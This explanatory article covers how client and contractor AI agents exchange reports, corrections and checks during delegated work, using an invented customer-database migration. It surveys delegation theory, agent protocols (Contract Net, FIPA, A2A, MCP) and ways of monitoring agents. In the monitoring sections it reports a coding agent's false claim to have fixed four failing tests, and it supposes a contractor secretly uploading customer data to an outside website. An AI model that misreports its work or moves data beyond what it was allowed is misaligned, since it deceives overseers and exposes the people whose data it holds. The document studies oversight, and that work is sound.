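# How clients and contractor agents monitor, correct and inform each other during a delegated task

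## What passes between a client and a contractor after a task is handed over?

In delegation, a client hands over part of its plan to a contractor, which agrees to carry it out, and the client relies on the result. Both are agents, meaning that they pursue goals by acting. Each may be a person, a firm, or an AI agent, which is a program built around a language model that plans its own steps and uses software tools. Their dealings rarely end at the handover. The client may want to look at unfinished work or may change its mind about what it wants. The contractor may run into something the client did not foresee, or find that the money will run out. Whoever sets up the delegation therefore has to decide how the two will exchange information and corrections before the work is finished.

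One invented job is the example throughout. A retailer's client agent hires a contractor agent to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one by Friday, on a budget of $200.

### The task and the contract

Much of the vocabulary comes from Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two researchers at the Italian National Research Council who worked on cooperation between software agents. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) defines delegation in terms of plans. An agent A delegates to another agent B when A has a goal, needs or would like an action by B, and includes that action in its own plan. Adoption is the same relation from B's side: B takes on a goal because A has it, and for as long as A has it. Falcone and Castelfranchi write the delegated task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world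 that results from it. Delegates(A, B, τ) means that A delegates τ to B.

A task is defined as a pair, an action α and a result g, because a request usually names only one of them. A client that asks for an action also wants some result from it, and any result it asks for requires at least one action, possibly one it has never heard of. In the migration, α is the copying, with whatever conversion that requires, and g is the state in which all 40,000 customers are in the new database with their details intact. The contractor may run every copy command without an error and still leave a tenth of the addresses unreadable, so a client that asks how the job is going has to know whether it is asking about the action or the result.

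Some delegation involves no agreement. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, one agent, A, counts on something that another agent, B, will do anyway, and B may not know that A is relying on it. If the retailer's nightly backup program already copied customer records to the new database, the client agent could leave the job to that program. The only information to pass between them would be what the client observed for itself. Under a contract, which they also call strict delegation, B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task, and A knows that B has accepted.

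Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the contract as ten conditions that the client and contractor both believe hold, each knowing that the other believes it too. They include that the task is one of the client's goals, that the contractor has the power to achieve it, that the client expects the contractor to achieve it in time, that the contractor intends to do so and has committed itself to the client, and that the client does not intend to do the task itself while relying on the contractor. These conditions describe the moment of agreement, and several could prove false within days. The contractor may lack the password for one table, and so lack the power to complete the task. A slow network may make finishing by Friday unrealistic. If the retailer cancels the new database, the contractor should stop, because it adopted the goal only for as long as the client had it, but it will keep copying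 until someone tells it. Much of the communication during a task is one side telling the other that a condition has changed. Their 1999 paper presents a static framework and leaves to later work how delegation should vary with intermediate results.

### Open and closed delegation

A client can specify every step of a task or almost none. In closed delegation (called "close" or "pure executive" delegation in the 1999 paper), the client expects the contractor only to execute one or more elementary actions. In open delegation, the client specifies a complex or abstract action, or only a result, and the contractor decides how to achieve it. Most requests fall between the two. "Run this script on the customer table at nine o'clock" is near the closed end, and "have our customers in the new database by Friday" is near the open end.

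Delegation can also be open about whether and when to act. Suppose the contractor is to switch the retailer's website over to the new database. The instruction "Switch when the row counts match" states the condition in full, whereas "Switch when the copy is good enough to use" leaves the contractor to work out what counts as good enough and when the copy meets that standard. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, even the fully stated condition is not quite closed, because the contractor carries out the test on its own, and a test may be a complex action that needs a separate plan.

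In open delegation, a client that delegates a practical action, such as copying records, also delegates meta-actions: searching for a plan, applying it, and sometimes choosing between alternatives. A contractor has discretion over a task when some decision about the task is left to it.

Clients leave tasks open for convenience, or because they lack the know-how to specify them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call openness fundamental for a further reason, which is that the client often does not know what conditions will be like where and when the contractor does the work, so it could not write complete instructions even if it wanted to. They also reach what they call a radical conclusion, that delegation to an autonomous agent always requires some openness, because the agent cannot avoid monitoring and adapting its own actions while it performs them. In the version of the migration where the client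 supplies a script, if the connection drops at record 17,312, the contractor has to notice and then retry, resume from the next record or start the table again. A longer script could cover that case and many others, but the contractor would still have to recognise which case it was in.

By the paper's definition, retrying a dropped connection involves discretion, because whether to retry is a decision about the task. This arguably stretches the word, since retrying looks more like execution than judgement, and an ordinary copying program does it by a fixed rule. The argument shows only that agents that monitor their own work always have some discretion. Falcone and Castelfranchi base it on definitions and diagrams and report no experiment. How much the remaining discretion matters depends on the job. Resuming in the wrong place and skipping one customer does little harm, but if the contractor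 writes several thousand customers twice and the billing system then charges them twice, the client would have done better to specify how to handle dropped connections.

Openness also affects what the two sides need to tell each other. A contractor that receives only part of a plan may not know the rest, and a client that delegates openly may not know the sub-plan that the contractor has chosen. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the two can then be carrying out a plan that nobody knows in full, although at least one agent knows each part. In the migration, the client knows that the retailer will write to all its customers on Saturday, but the contractor does not. The contractor has found that the old database holds customer numbers in two formats, which the client does not know. Either fact might change what the other side ought to do.

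The more able an agent is to solve problems and choose between courses of action, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely the client is to get something it did not expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider a willing contractor and set aside agents with goals of their own, so the surprises in their account come from attempts to help, as when a contractor does more than the client asked or does something different that it thinks is better. They argue that even then the client cannot give up control completely. The client's need for control would presumably be greater if the contractor had its own goals.

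### Control

Falcone and Castelfranchi use the word "control" in two senses. In the introduction to their 1999 paper, it covers both monitoring and intervention. The client gets feedback on how the work is going and acts on it. Later in the paper, they define control more narrowly as an action meant to find out whether another action has succeeded, or whether some state of the world has come about or still holds. "Checking" is a clearer word for the narrower sense, and using it leaves "control" free to mean feedback and intervention together.

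Discovering that the copy is corrupt does a client little good if it can't reach the contractor. Even a client that can halt the contractor at any moment needs to check on the work to have grounds for deciding when to do so.

The feedback also has to come early enough for the contractor to act on it. Suppose the contractor starts at nine on Monday morning, copies 1,000 records an hour around the clock, and pays 0.4 cents a record for computing. A clean run takes 40 hours and costs 160 dollars, which leaves 40 dollars of the budget. If the contractor has one column wrong from the start, it will have to copy every finished record again, and 40 dollars pays for only 10,000 records. The contractor can therefore fix the error within the budget only if the client finds it and tells the contractor within the first ten hours. The deadline is Friday, and even a complete second run would end on Thursday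 afternoon, so money runs short before time does. A client that schedules its only check for Wednesday, with just the deadline in mind, will find the error too late for the contractor to fix it within the budget.

Feedback comes early enough if there is still time and money to make the repair. When an error spreads as the work continues, the repair takes more of both the longer the error goes uncorrected. Some actions can't be repaired at all. If the contractor deletes each old record as soon as it has copied it, any detail lost in copying can't be recovered, so the copy has to be checked before the original is deleted.

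Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, distinguish control that prevents violations and mistakes from control that prevents failure or damage after a mistake. The ten-hour limit is the second kind. Preventive control works partly because the contractor knows that someone may look, so it raises questions about trust and surveillance.

In the 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi say there are at least four options for checking the work, on the simplifying assumption that a single agent does it. The client can compare the two databases itself. It can delegate the checking to the contractor along with the work, and take the contractor's word that the records match. It can give the checking to a third agent, such as an auditing program not involved in the copying. Or it can go without checking, which may be sensible where a failure would do little harm or would be noticed at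 once.

The client need not announce its choice. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the allocation may be implicit in the request, in the roles of the two agents or in their earlier dealings. An implicit allocation can leave the result unverified without anyone having chosen that. For example, the client agent may assume that the contractor verifies its own output, because the last contractor did, while this contractor assumes that the retailer has an auditor.

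Even when the client gives up checking, the contractor still monitors its own actions, because it could not carry them out otherwise. But no agent is assigned to verify that the result holds. The four possibilities cover only checking. An auditing program that finds 300 customers missing may have no power to halt the copying, so the client must decide separately whom the auditor tells and who may act on the finding.

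Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, say that a contractor's autonomy depends on four things: the degree and kind of control, the openness of the delegation, the contractor's freedom to start or restart negotiation, and the strength of the delegation. They stress that the client can widen or narrow this autonomy and that the contractor, too, can have cooperative reasons for changing the delegation it received. To make these adjustments, the two need a way to communicate during the task. The 2001 paper contains what its abstract calls preliminary hints about protocols, and Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010), in *Trust Theory*, devote separate sections to the channels for such adjustments and to the protocols.

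### The four channels

What happens between the handover and the finished work can be classified by which side acts and whether that side is observing the work or correcting it. The table classifies the first day of the migration this way.

| Channel | Who acts | What the act does | On Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Client | Observes the work | At three o'clock the client opens the new database, reads fifty records and finds that postcodes have lost their leading zeros. |
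| Guidance | Client | Corrects the work | The client writes: "Store postcodes as text and recopy the records already moved. Deadline and budget stand." |
| Reporting | Contractor | Passes an observation to the client | At noon the contractor writes: "3,000 of 40,000 records copied, 12 dollars spent, finish expected early Wednesday." |
| Self-monitoring | Contractor | Observes its own work, and leads to repairs | After every 1,000 records the contractor compares row counts. It finds the second batch twelve short and copies the missing twelve. |

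The contractor's half of the table is divided less clearly than the client's. A client checks and corrects in separate acts because the contractor is doing the work. A contractor can often fix a fault in its own work as soon as it finds it, so checking and correcting happen together. A report passes an observation to an agent that may want to act on it, but does not itself correct anything.

Inspection and reporting both give the client information, but the client chooses what to look at in an inspection, while the contractor chooses what goes into a report. Every figure in the noon report is accurate, but the report contains nothing about postcodes because the contractor was counting rows and dollars. The client found the postcode fault by checking fifty records, which was enough only because the fault was common. If one customer in ten has a postcode that begins with a zero, a random sample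 of fifty will include at least one such customer more than 99 times in 100. A fault that affects one record in a thousand would turn up in only about 5 such samples in 100. The contractor handles every record anyway, so it could find the rare fault much more easily, provided that it knew to look and the client could believe its report.

By three o'clock the contractor has copied 6,000 records. Recopying them adds 24 dollars and brings the expected total to 184 dollars, so the guidance comes in time. It also means the contractor can no longer choose how to store postcodes. Even a small correction like this makes an open delegation slightly more closed, and guidance can go further by changing the task's terms or stopping it.

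The client never hears about the twelve missing records, because it learns of the contractor's self-monitoring only if the contractor reports it. Here the omission is probably harmless. It would matter more if every batch came up short, since that would suggest a fault in the old database that the retailer would want to know about. When the client delegates the checking to the contractor, it sees only the contractor's reports of those checks. If a third agent does the checking instead, the client gets a report from an agent that did not do the work.

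Self-monitoring is also the only one of the four that needs no preparation before the work starts. To inspect a database, the client needs permission to read it. To report, the contractor needs to know where to send the report and in what form. Guidance requires a contractor that reads its messages while it works. If this contractor had read them only after finishing, it would have seen the correction about postcodes early on Wednesday, when it would have had 40,000 records to copy again and 40 dollars left.

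## Which messages do agent protocols provide for this?

The client's correction about postcodes could reach the contractor on Monday only because the two agents had already agreed on how to send and read such messages. An agent protocol is an agreement that lists the types of message and sets rules for who may send each one and when. An early example, Contract Net, dates from 1980.

### Contract Net

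*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) presents a protocol designed for networks of computers that solve a problem together because none of them has enough information to solve it alone. Smith calls each computer a node and the client the manager. A node can be the manager of one task and the contractor for another at the same time.

His example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts a task announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and be in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline for bids. Node 42 answers with a bid that gives its position and lists its three sensors. Node 25 then sends an award naming the two sensors node 42 must use. The manager chooses sensor nodes to get a good spread of sensors,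 and a sensor node chooses a manager that is close by. Bids are binding, so the contractor doesn't have to confirm the award.

Once work starts, the two sides can use a few more message types. A contractor sends a final report when it has finished and an interim report when it has finished part of the task. Smith meant interim reports for tasks that produce a series of results. The contractor sends one result, then suspends the task until the manager tells it to continue. An interim report therefore both informs the manager and lets it check the work before more is done. If the migration contractor sent one after every 1,000 records, a wrong column would spoil only four dollars' worth of copying before the client could notice. But the contractor would also stop 39 times before the last batch, and if the client took two hours to answer each time, the 40-hour job would end on Saturday morning.

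Everything else goes into an information message, which either side can send at any time during the work. The contractor could use one for its noon progress report, and the client could use one for the correction about postcodes. A node has separate processors for messages and tasks, and Smith assumes that they run concurrently, so the contractor can receive the correction while it is copying. For each type of task, a programmer has to write a procedure that determines what the contractor does with the information. Without one, CNET, the simulation Smith used to try out the protocol, would store the correction in the node's local database, and it would have no effect on the copying.

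The manager can also send a termination message. The contractor then stops the task and any outstanding subcontracts. Here too, a programmer may supply a cleanup procedure, but by default the node takes no further action.

In the formal specification at the end of the paper, Smith marks the message types that a basic implementation can leave out. These include termination and information messages but not reports. A client in a basic Contract Net could therefore receive reports on the work but have no message for changing it. Even telling a suspended contractor to continue requires an information message.

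### What FIPA kept

In December 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities that wrote specifications for software agents, adopted its own version of Contract Net as a standard. FIPA (2002) describes this version as a minor modification of the original that adds rejection and confirmation messages. That description fits the hiring stage, in which the client sends a call for proposals, each contractor proposes or refuses, and the client accepts or rejects each proposal. A proposal states the contractor's conditions, such as its price or finishing time, and binds the contractor once the client accepts.

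The differences are larger after the acceptance. In FIPA's version, the contractor sends a message that it has finished, that it has finished with a certain result, or that it has failed. Smith's protocol had no failure message. Its contractor could report only results and had no standard way to tell the manager that it couldn't finish. But FIPA's version has no interim reports, and no information messages to carry a correction during the work.

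The client can still cancel at any point, and the contractor replies either that it has ended the interaction or that the cancellation has failed. FIPA defines cancelling only "roughly", as meaning that the client has lost interest and that the interaction should end in a way acceptable to both sides. This gives the contractor more say than a termination message does, but the standard has no messages for agreeing on what is acceptable. FIPA also explicitly leaves several matters aside, including the effects of cancelling actions and protocols nested inside one another. It therefore has no counterpart to Smith's rule that subcontracts end with the main contract.

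A programmer could make up for some of the loss with other standards in the same set. Under the Query protocol, one agent asks another whether a statement is true, so the client could ask whether the row counts match so far. Under Request When, an agent agrees to act once some condition holds, so the client could ask for a message when spending passes 150 dollars. The programmer would have to connect these conversations to the migration, since the Contract Net standard doesn't. FIPA says users will almost certainly have to elaborate on its basic patterns.

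### Agent2Agent

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists 1.0.0 as the latest release. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April 2026, though an organisation can support a protocol without using it much.

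In A2A, a contractor publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. There is no bidding, so a client simply sends the contractor a message. If the request needs more than a quick reply, the contractor creates a task with an identifier and a state. Most of what the client learns during the work comes from changes in that state.

A new task is *submitted*, then *working* once the contractor has started. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, classes most of the other states as interrupted or terminal. In the interrupted states, *input required* and *authorisation required*, the contractor is waiting for something from the client. For example, a contractor that lacked the password for a table would use *authorisation required*. The task ends when it reaches a terminal state, which can be *completed*, *failed*, *cancelled* or *rejected*.

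An A2A contractor can mark a task *rejected* when the client first sends it, or later, if it decides that it can't or won't go on. Any penalty for withdrawing would have to come from a separate agreement. Under FIPA's standard, a contractor that withdraws later has broken a binding commitment and has to report a failure.

Suppose the retailer's client agent uses A2A for the migration, and this time the contractor handles the postcodes correctly. The job could go as follows.

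| When | What happens | State of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The client sends the job with its deadline and budget. The contractor creates a task and returns the identifier. | Submitted |
| A minute later | The contractor starts copying. | Working |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | The contractor has copied 10,000 records and spent 40 dollars. It finds customer numbers in a second format and asks: "Convert these to the new format, or keep them as they are?" | Input required |
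| Monday, 9 p.m. | The client answers "Convert them" in a message that carries the task's identifier. The contractor resumes copying. | Working |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The retailer has given up on the new database, and the client cancels the task. The contractor has copied 28,000 records and spent 112 dollars. | Cancelled |

Nobody can restart the task after that. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an explanatory page from before version 1.0, explains that this keeps a finished task a reliable record and ties each piece of output to one task. If the retailer changes its mind on Wednesday, the client has to open a new task. The client can give it the same context identifier, which groups related tasks, and refer to the old task. The client would also be wise to tell the contractor to begin at record 28,001.

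If the postcodes had gone wrong, the client could have sent a correction without being asked, in a message with the task's identifier, as it did with the answer about customer numbers. The task's state would have been *working* both before and after the correction, and no state indicates that the contractor has read an instruction or is following it. To find out, the client would have needed a written reply from the contractor or had to check the new records.

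### Polling, streaming and push

The contractor asked its question at seven in the evening and got an answer at nine. The delay depends partly on how the client receives updates, and A2A provides three ways to receive them.

A client can poll for a task's current state at any time with the GetTask operation. If this client polls every four hours from nine in the morning, it calls at one, five and nine, so the question waits two hours. With streaming, the client keeps a connection open and the contractor sends each change as it occurs. Google Cloud's page on the version 1.0 operations, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes a streaming operation, SubscribeToTask, that lets a client start receiving updates on any task that hasn't ended. For push notifications, the client gives the contractor a web address in advance, and the contractor's server posts updates there. An early version of the A2A Project's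 specification describes push as suited to long-running tasks and to clients that don't stay connected, both of which fit a 40-hour migration.

The three also differ in what they require. A client that polls only needs to be able to reach the contractor, but one that wants push notifications must have an address the contractor can reach. Not every contractor offers streaming or push notifications. The agent card shows whether each is supported, and a sample card published by the Agentic AI Foundation has streaming enabled and push notifications disabled. A client that plans to disconnect overnight should check the card before handing over the job.

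The two-hour wait over customer numbers delayed the work but cost no money, because the contractor had stopped. If the client reads an update late while the contractor is still copying with a column wrong, the delay costs money too.

A client decides when to poll, but it reads a record that the contractor keeps, so it is asking for a report rather than inspecting the work. If the contractor has miscounted, GetTask will return the wrong count however often the client calls it. Streaming and push bring the contractor's account to the client sooner but don't make it more reliable.

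### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, such as a search engine or a company's database. One program, the server, offers the tool, and another calls it on the agent's behalf. Many such calls are clear cases of closed delegation, such as "run this query and return the rows". But the tool may itself be an agent that works for hours, in which case the caller is a client that needs to hear from it.

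In the version dated 25 November 2025, a caller that wants progress messages attaches a token to its request. The server can then send messages containing that token, a number that must rise each time, and optionally a total and a line of text. "3,000 of 40,000 records copied" fits this form. The server may also send nothing. A rising number would not reveal the postcode fault, just as the row counts in Monday's noon report did not.

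To cancel a request, the caller sends the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. The server should stop, free the resources it was using and send no response. It may ignore the message if it can't stop the work. A caller that receives no response therefore can't tell whether the server has stopped or is still running, which matters if the server is spending the caller's money.

A server can also ask for input during a call by sending a short form, which the calling program shows to the user. The user can fill it in, decline or dismiss it. The question about customer numbers would suit such a form. Unlike the A2A question, it would go to a person, so a question sent at seven in the evening might not be answered until morning.

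The November 2025 version also introduced tasks for long calls. The server returns an identifier at once, and the caller polls for the state and collects the result later. The states are *working*, *input required*, *completed*, *failed* and *cancelled*, nearly the same list as in A2A. Tasks were experimental in that version, so later versions may well handle them differently.

If the new database has an MCP server, the client agent can also use it to read fifty records without going through the contractor. A2A is meant for agents that may be opaque to one another, and its task updates contain only what the contractor puts in them. A client that hands over the migration through A2A and reads the database through MCP therefore has a second source of information, if it has permission to read the tables.

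### What the specifications leave open

When the client cancels on Tuesday afternoon, the new database holds the details of 28,000 customers. The retailer presumably wants them deleted, but cancelling the task doesn't settle whether the contractor has to delete them. Smith leaves any clean-up to the programmer, and FIPA doesn't cover it. Google Cloud describes the A2A operation as "Cancels a task in progress." Its *Package a2a.v1*, which appears to document an earlier interface, tells clients to expect no more updates on the task if the contractor supports cancelling. A contractor that did delete the records would therefore have no update in which to report the deletion. The client can avoid the problem by including the clean-up in the original job or opening a new task for it.

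Stopping at once can also be worse than carrying on. If the contractor has been deleting each old record after copying it, a cancellation at record 28,000 leaves the retailer's customer records split between two databases. The contractor should then restore the old records before it stops, which takes time and money. None of the cancellation messages has a field where the client can grant that time and money.

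The protocols also have no standard place to state which decisions the contractor may make alone and which it must refer back to the client. An award in Contract Net can name the sensors to use, and a call for proposals under FIPA's standard can include conditions on how the contractor does the work. In A2A, the client would normally put such limits in the message that describes the job. On Monday evening the contractor chose to ask about the customer numbers. If it had converted them without asking, the task would have stayed in the *working* state, and the contractor would have broken no rule of the protocol.

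In FIPA's shortest completion message, the contractor states only that it has finished, without giving evidence. A final report in Contract Net contains results, but by default the manager's node files them without checking them. An A2A contractor marks its own task *completed*, and it can do so without supplying a row count or a sample of records. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed agent cards, which can help a client confirm whose card it is reading, but evidence about the copying would require a signed report on the work itself.

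Some of these gaps are understandable, because a protocol for sensor networks, databases and travel bookings can't specify what counts as good evidence in each. Smith says that his protocol supplies a framework and leaves users the difficult job of filling it in. This reason is weaker for cancellation, because for almost any task it makes sense to ask whether any partial work remains and whether the contractor has undone it. A standard reply to a cancellation could have a field for each answer.

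The table sets the four protocols against the four channels.

| Protocol | Inspection | Guidance | Reporting | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net (1980) | No message | Information messages, including the instruction to continue after an interim report; termination | Interim and final reports; information messages | No message |
| FIPA Contract Net (December 2002) | No message | Cancellation | Finished, finished with a result, or failed | No message |
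| A2A 1.0 (March 2026) | No message | Messages that carry the task's identifier; cancellation | Task states and updates, by polling, streaming or push; requests for input or authorisation | No message |
| MCP (version of November 2025) | Direct access to data, where the client has its own connection | Answers to forms; cancellation | Progress messages; task states; requests for input | No message |

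## What can the client see of the work?

The client found the postcode fault by opening the new database and reading fifty records. It could also have read the contractor's log of commands, or the notes in which the contractor worked out how to store postcodes before copying anything. The client would have learned something different from each of these sources, and each would have taken a different amount of effort to check.

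In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a design for delegation among agents. They classify ways of monitoring a delegated task by five choices. The client can check the result or follow the process. It can ask the contractor about progress, or look for the effects of the work in a place that both can see. It may see only the contractor's inputs and outputs, or its internal reasoning as well. The contractor may disclose the data it works on, or prove something about the data cryptographically. The fifth choice applies only when contractors hire others. The client can then monitor a contractor directly or rely on signed reports about its subcontractors. The paper lists a lightweight and an intensive option for each choice, and Tomašev and colleagues expect a robust system to combine several.

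### Results and process

A check of the result comes after the work is done and can be as simple as a yes or no. When the contractor finishes early on Wednesday, the client can compare the two databases. One comparison takes little effort, but it comes too late for a full repair within the budget, and it doesn't show how the contractor did the work. If the contractor had uploaded the customer table to an outside file-conversion website, the new database would still look correct, even though the retailer would have disclosed 40,000 people's details to a stranger.

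A correct result can also come from a method that won't work next time. Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, from a computational biology laboratory they observed for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light near them was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance. Only when the team reviewed the agent's steps did it discover that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

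To monitor the process, the client tracks intermediate states and the contractor's methods and use of resources. In the migration, a list of the network connections the contractor opened would reveal the upload, just as the fifty records read on Monday revealed the postcode fault. Tomašev and colleagues consider process monitoring essential for tasks that are long or critical, or in which the method matters as much as the result. The migration is long, and its method matters because it involves personal data. But someone has to collect and read the records of the work, and if a program reads them, every step it examines costs money.

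A client that watches the process can still miss a fault. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent has to label whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1. If the agent moves data between two such languages without adjusting for this, every label can be off by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. A similar mistake in the migration would give every customer the next customer's address, and the row counts would still match.

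### Asking and observing

The simplest way to follow the process is to poll the contractor or subscribe to its updates, which Tomašev and colleagues call direct monitoring. In indirect monitoring, the client infers progress from changes in a shared file system, database or version control repository. This is less intrusive, but they warn that it may be less precise and that it works poorly where the client can't see everything the contractor affects.

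In direct monitoring, the client asks the contractor for its status, so it sees only what the contractor reports. At seven on Monday evening, a status request returns "10,000 records copied, 40 dollars spent". The client can also count the rows in the new database itself. This count confirms the 10,000 records but doesn't show the spending. If the count stayed at 10,000 until nine, the client couldn't tell from it whether the contractor had crashed or was waiting for an answer about customer numbers. Both checks take seconds, so the client may as well make both. If the contractor reports 10,000 records and the database holds 9,400, the client knows to investigate.

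Traces are most useful when something other than the contractor writes them, such as the log a database server can keep of the commands it receives. A progress file that the contractor writes to a shared folder is still the contractor's own report.

### When there is too much to read

An agent can easily record more of its work than anyone can use. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that divide a task among themselves. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Someone checking the answer against the log would need about half an hour to read it.

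The records are long, and Passi and Singh found that they are also scattered across plans, action logs, tool calls and the agent's memory. Users often can't work out from them why the agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy. Users who watch the agent while it runs may see the plan change before they have understood it. Passi and Singh think designs should start from what a person needs to notice, but many show what the system can easily produce, such as a scrolling log. They recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning a few cues that reveal a failure while someone can still act on it.

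The lead researcher at the laboratory had one such cue for the walking flies, a plot of the left and right front legs' positions over time. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. A similar cue for the migration would be whether ten customers' new addresses match the delivery addresses on their last orders. Checking this takes a minute and would catch addresses that had moved to the wrong customer, which a log of successful copy commands would not.

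Passi and Singh also want users to be able to click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. A client who noticed a wrong postcode could then go straight to the conversion rule that caused the error.

This evidence is qualitative, and the cases come from one laboratory. Its staff were specialists who were building tests for agents and examined the runs afterwards for faults. People who only want a job done would presumably look less closely. A client agent can read 7,230 words in seconds, so length matters less to it than to a person, but reading them still takes compute, and the agent still has to know which words matter.

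### Asking for evidence in advance

A client can make the work easier to inspect by stating at the start what evidence it wants. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested this with coding agents. Its delegation contract has four parts: the task, the contractor's authority (which files it may change and which commands it may run), the work and evidence it must return, and the conditions of acceptance, such as who reviews the work and by what criteria.

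He used ten small jobs in a program of about 600 lines, such as fixing a bug, adding a missing test or correcting the documentation. Two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did each job from an ordinary, well-written request and also from an explicit contract with equivalent content. Four extra runs added a fixed template for the report, bringing the total to 64 runs, including 30 matched pairs. Hidden checks tested whether the work was correct. Three reviewers, all instances of Sonnet 4.6, then scored each piece of work without being told which kind of request had produced it.

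All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, and no agent changed a file outside its task, so the contract could not have improved the work itself. But it did raise the average score for sufficiency of evidence from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. The score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none, which is very unlikely to be chance. Ambiguity, for which 1 is the best score, fell from 1.30 to 1.07. The reviewers' confidence rose from 4.73 to 4.93, a difference that could be chance, and their decisions on whether to accept the work hardly changed.

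The contents of the reports changed most:

| Share of reports that contained | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with template (four runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The contract made the agents use 13 percent more tokens, the units of text by which vendors usually charge. It also increased the running time by 38 percent, from about 33 seconds to 45.

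By these measures, an explicit contract made the work easier to review. The study's design favored this result, because the contract asked for much of the evidence that the reviewers rewarded. Schmalbach did not measure review time, and the reports were more than twice as long with the contract. The reviewers came from the same family of models as the agents, and an AI assistant from that family ran the study and drafted the paper. Schmalbach limits the findings to small, well-specified tasks and names risky migrations as a case they don't cover.

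However, the table suggests that agents supply evidence when asked but seldom otherwise, and asking takes little effort. For the migration, the client could require a list of every conversion the contractor applied, with the number of records affected. An entry such as "Postcodes stored as numbers: 6,000" would have revealed the fault on Monday afternoon. The client would still have to check the evidence. One agent in the study claimed to have repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers missed the false claim.

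### Proof without disclosure

Sometimes the client is not allowed to see the data at all. In the migration, for example, privacy rules might bar the retailer's client agent from reading customers' details, although the contractor has permission. That rules out full disclosure, which is otherwise the most efficient arrangement. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods, including the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

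1. The client and the contractor agree on an exact statement and write it as a program. The statement might be that for every record in the old database, the new one holds a record with the same customer number and the same details, converted by the agreed rules.
2. The operator of each database publishes a fingerprint of its contents. This is a short string of characters that would change if any record changed, and from which nobody can work out the records.
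3. The contractor runs the program on the real records and produces a proof, which is a small file, that the statement holds for data with those two fingerprints.
4. The client runs a checking program on the statement, the fingerprints and the proof. The program quickly accepts or rejects the proof.

If the program accepts the proof, the client knows that the statement is true of those two databases, without having seen any addresses. A contractor that had lost 300 customer records could not produce an acceptable proof with any practical amount of computing. The client can rely on the proof without trusting the contractor, provided it trusts the fingerprints, so someone other than the contractor should supply them.

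The proof makes the client certain that the result satisfies the chosen statement, which is narrower than the certainty of the outcome that Tomašev and colleagues describe. If the agreed rules store postcodes as numbers, a database full of postcodes without their leading zeros satisfies the statement, and the proof is valid. The proof would also be valid if the retailer had wanted only its active customers moved, or if half the addresses in the old database were out of date. No computation on the records can show whether the statement matches what the retailer wants. The proof also doesn't cover conduct that the statement leaves out, so a contractor that had uploaded the table to an outside website could still prove that its copy was complete.

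Checking a proof is quick, but producing one usually takes far more computing than the work it covers and could easily use up the 40 dollars left in the budget. Tomašev and colleagues also mention computing on encrypted data, where the contractor runs an agreed check on encrypted records and only the client can decrypt the answer. Here too, someone has to decide what to check. For an ordinary migration, an auditing program with permission to read both databases could make the same comparison much more cheaply, if both sides trust it.

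### Written reasoning

When the contractor belongs to another company, the client can often judge it only by its inputs, its outputs and their direct consequences. Tomašev and colleagues call this black-box monitoring. In white-box monitoring, the client also sees the contractor's internal states and reasoning. In an agent built on a language model, the most readable of these is the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts.

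*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that models write this text mainly because it improves their performance, and that its usefulness to a monitor is a by-product. If a model has to write out the steps of a difficult plan to carry it out, a reader can find the plan in the text. For example, the contractor might write, "The postcode column contains only digits, so I'll store it as a number." A client that read this could correct the fault before the contractor had copied one record. A check of the new database could find the fault only after copying had begun.

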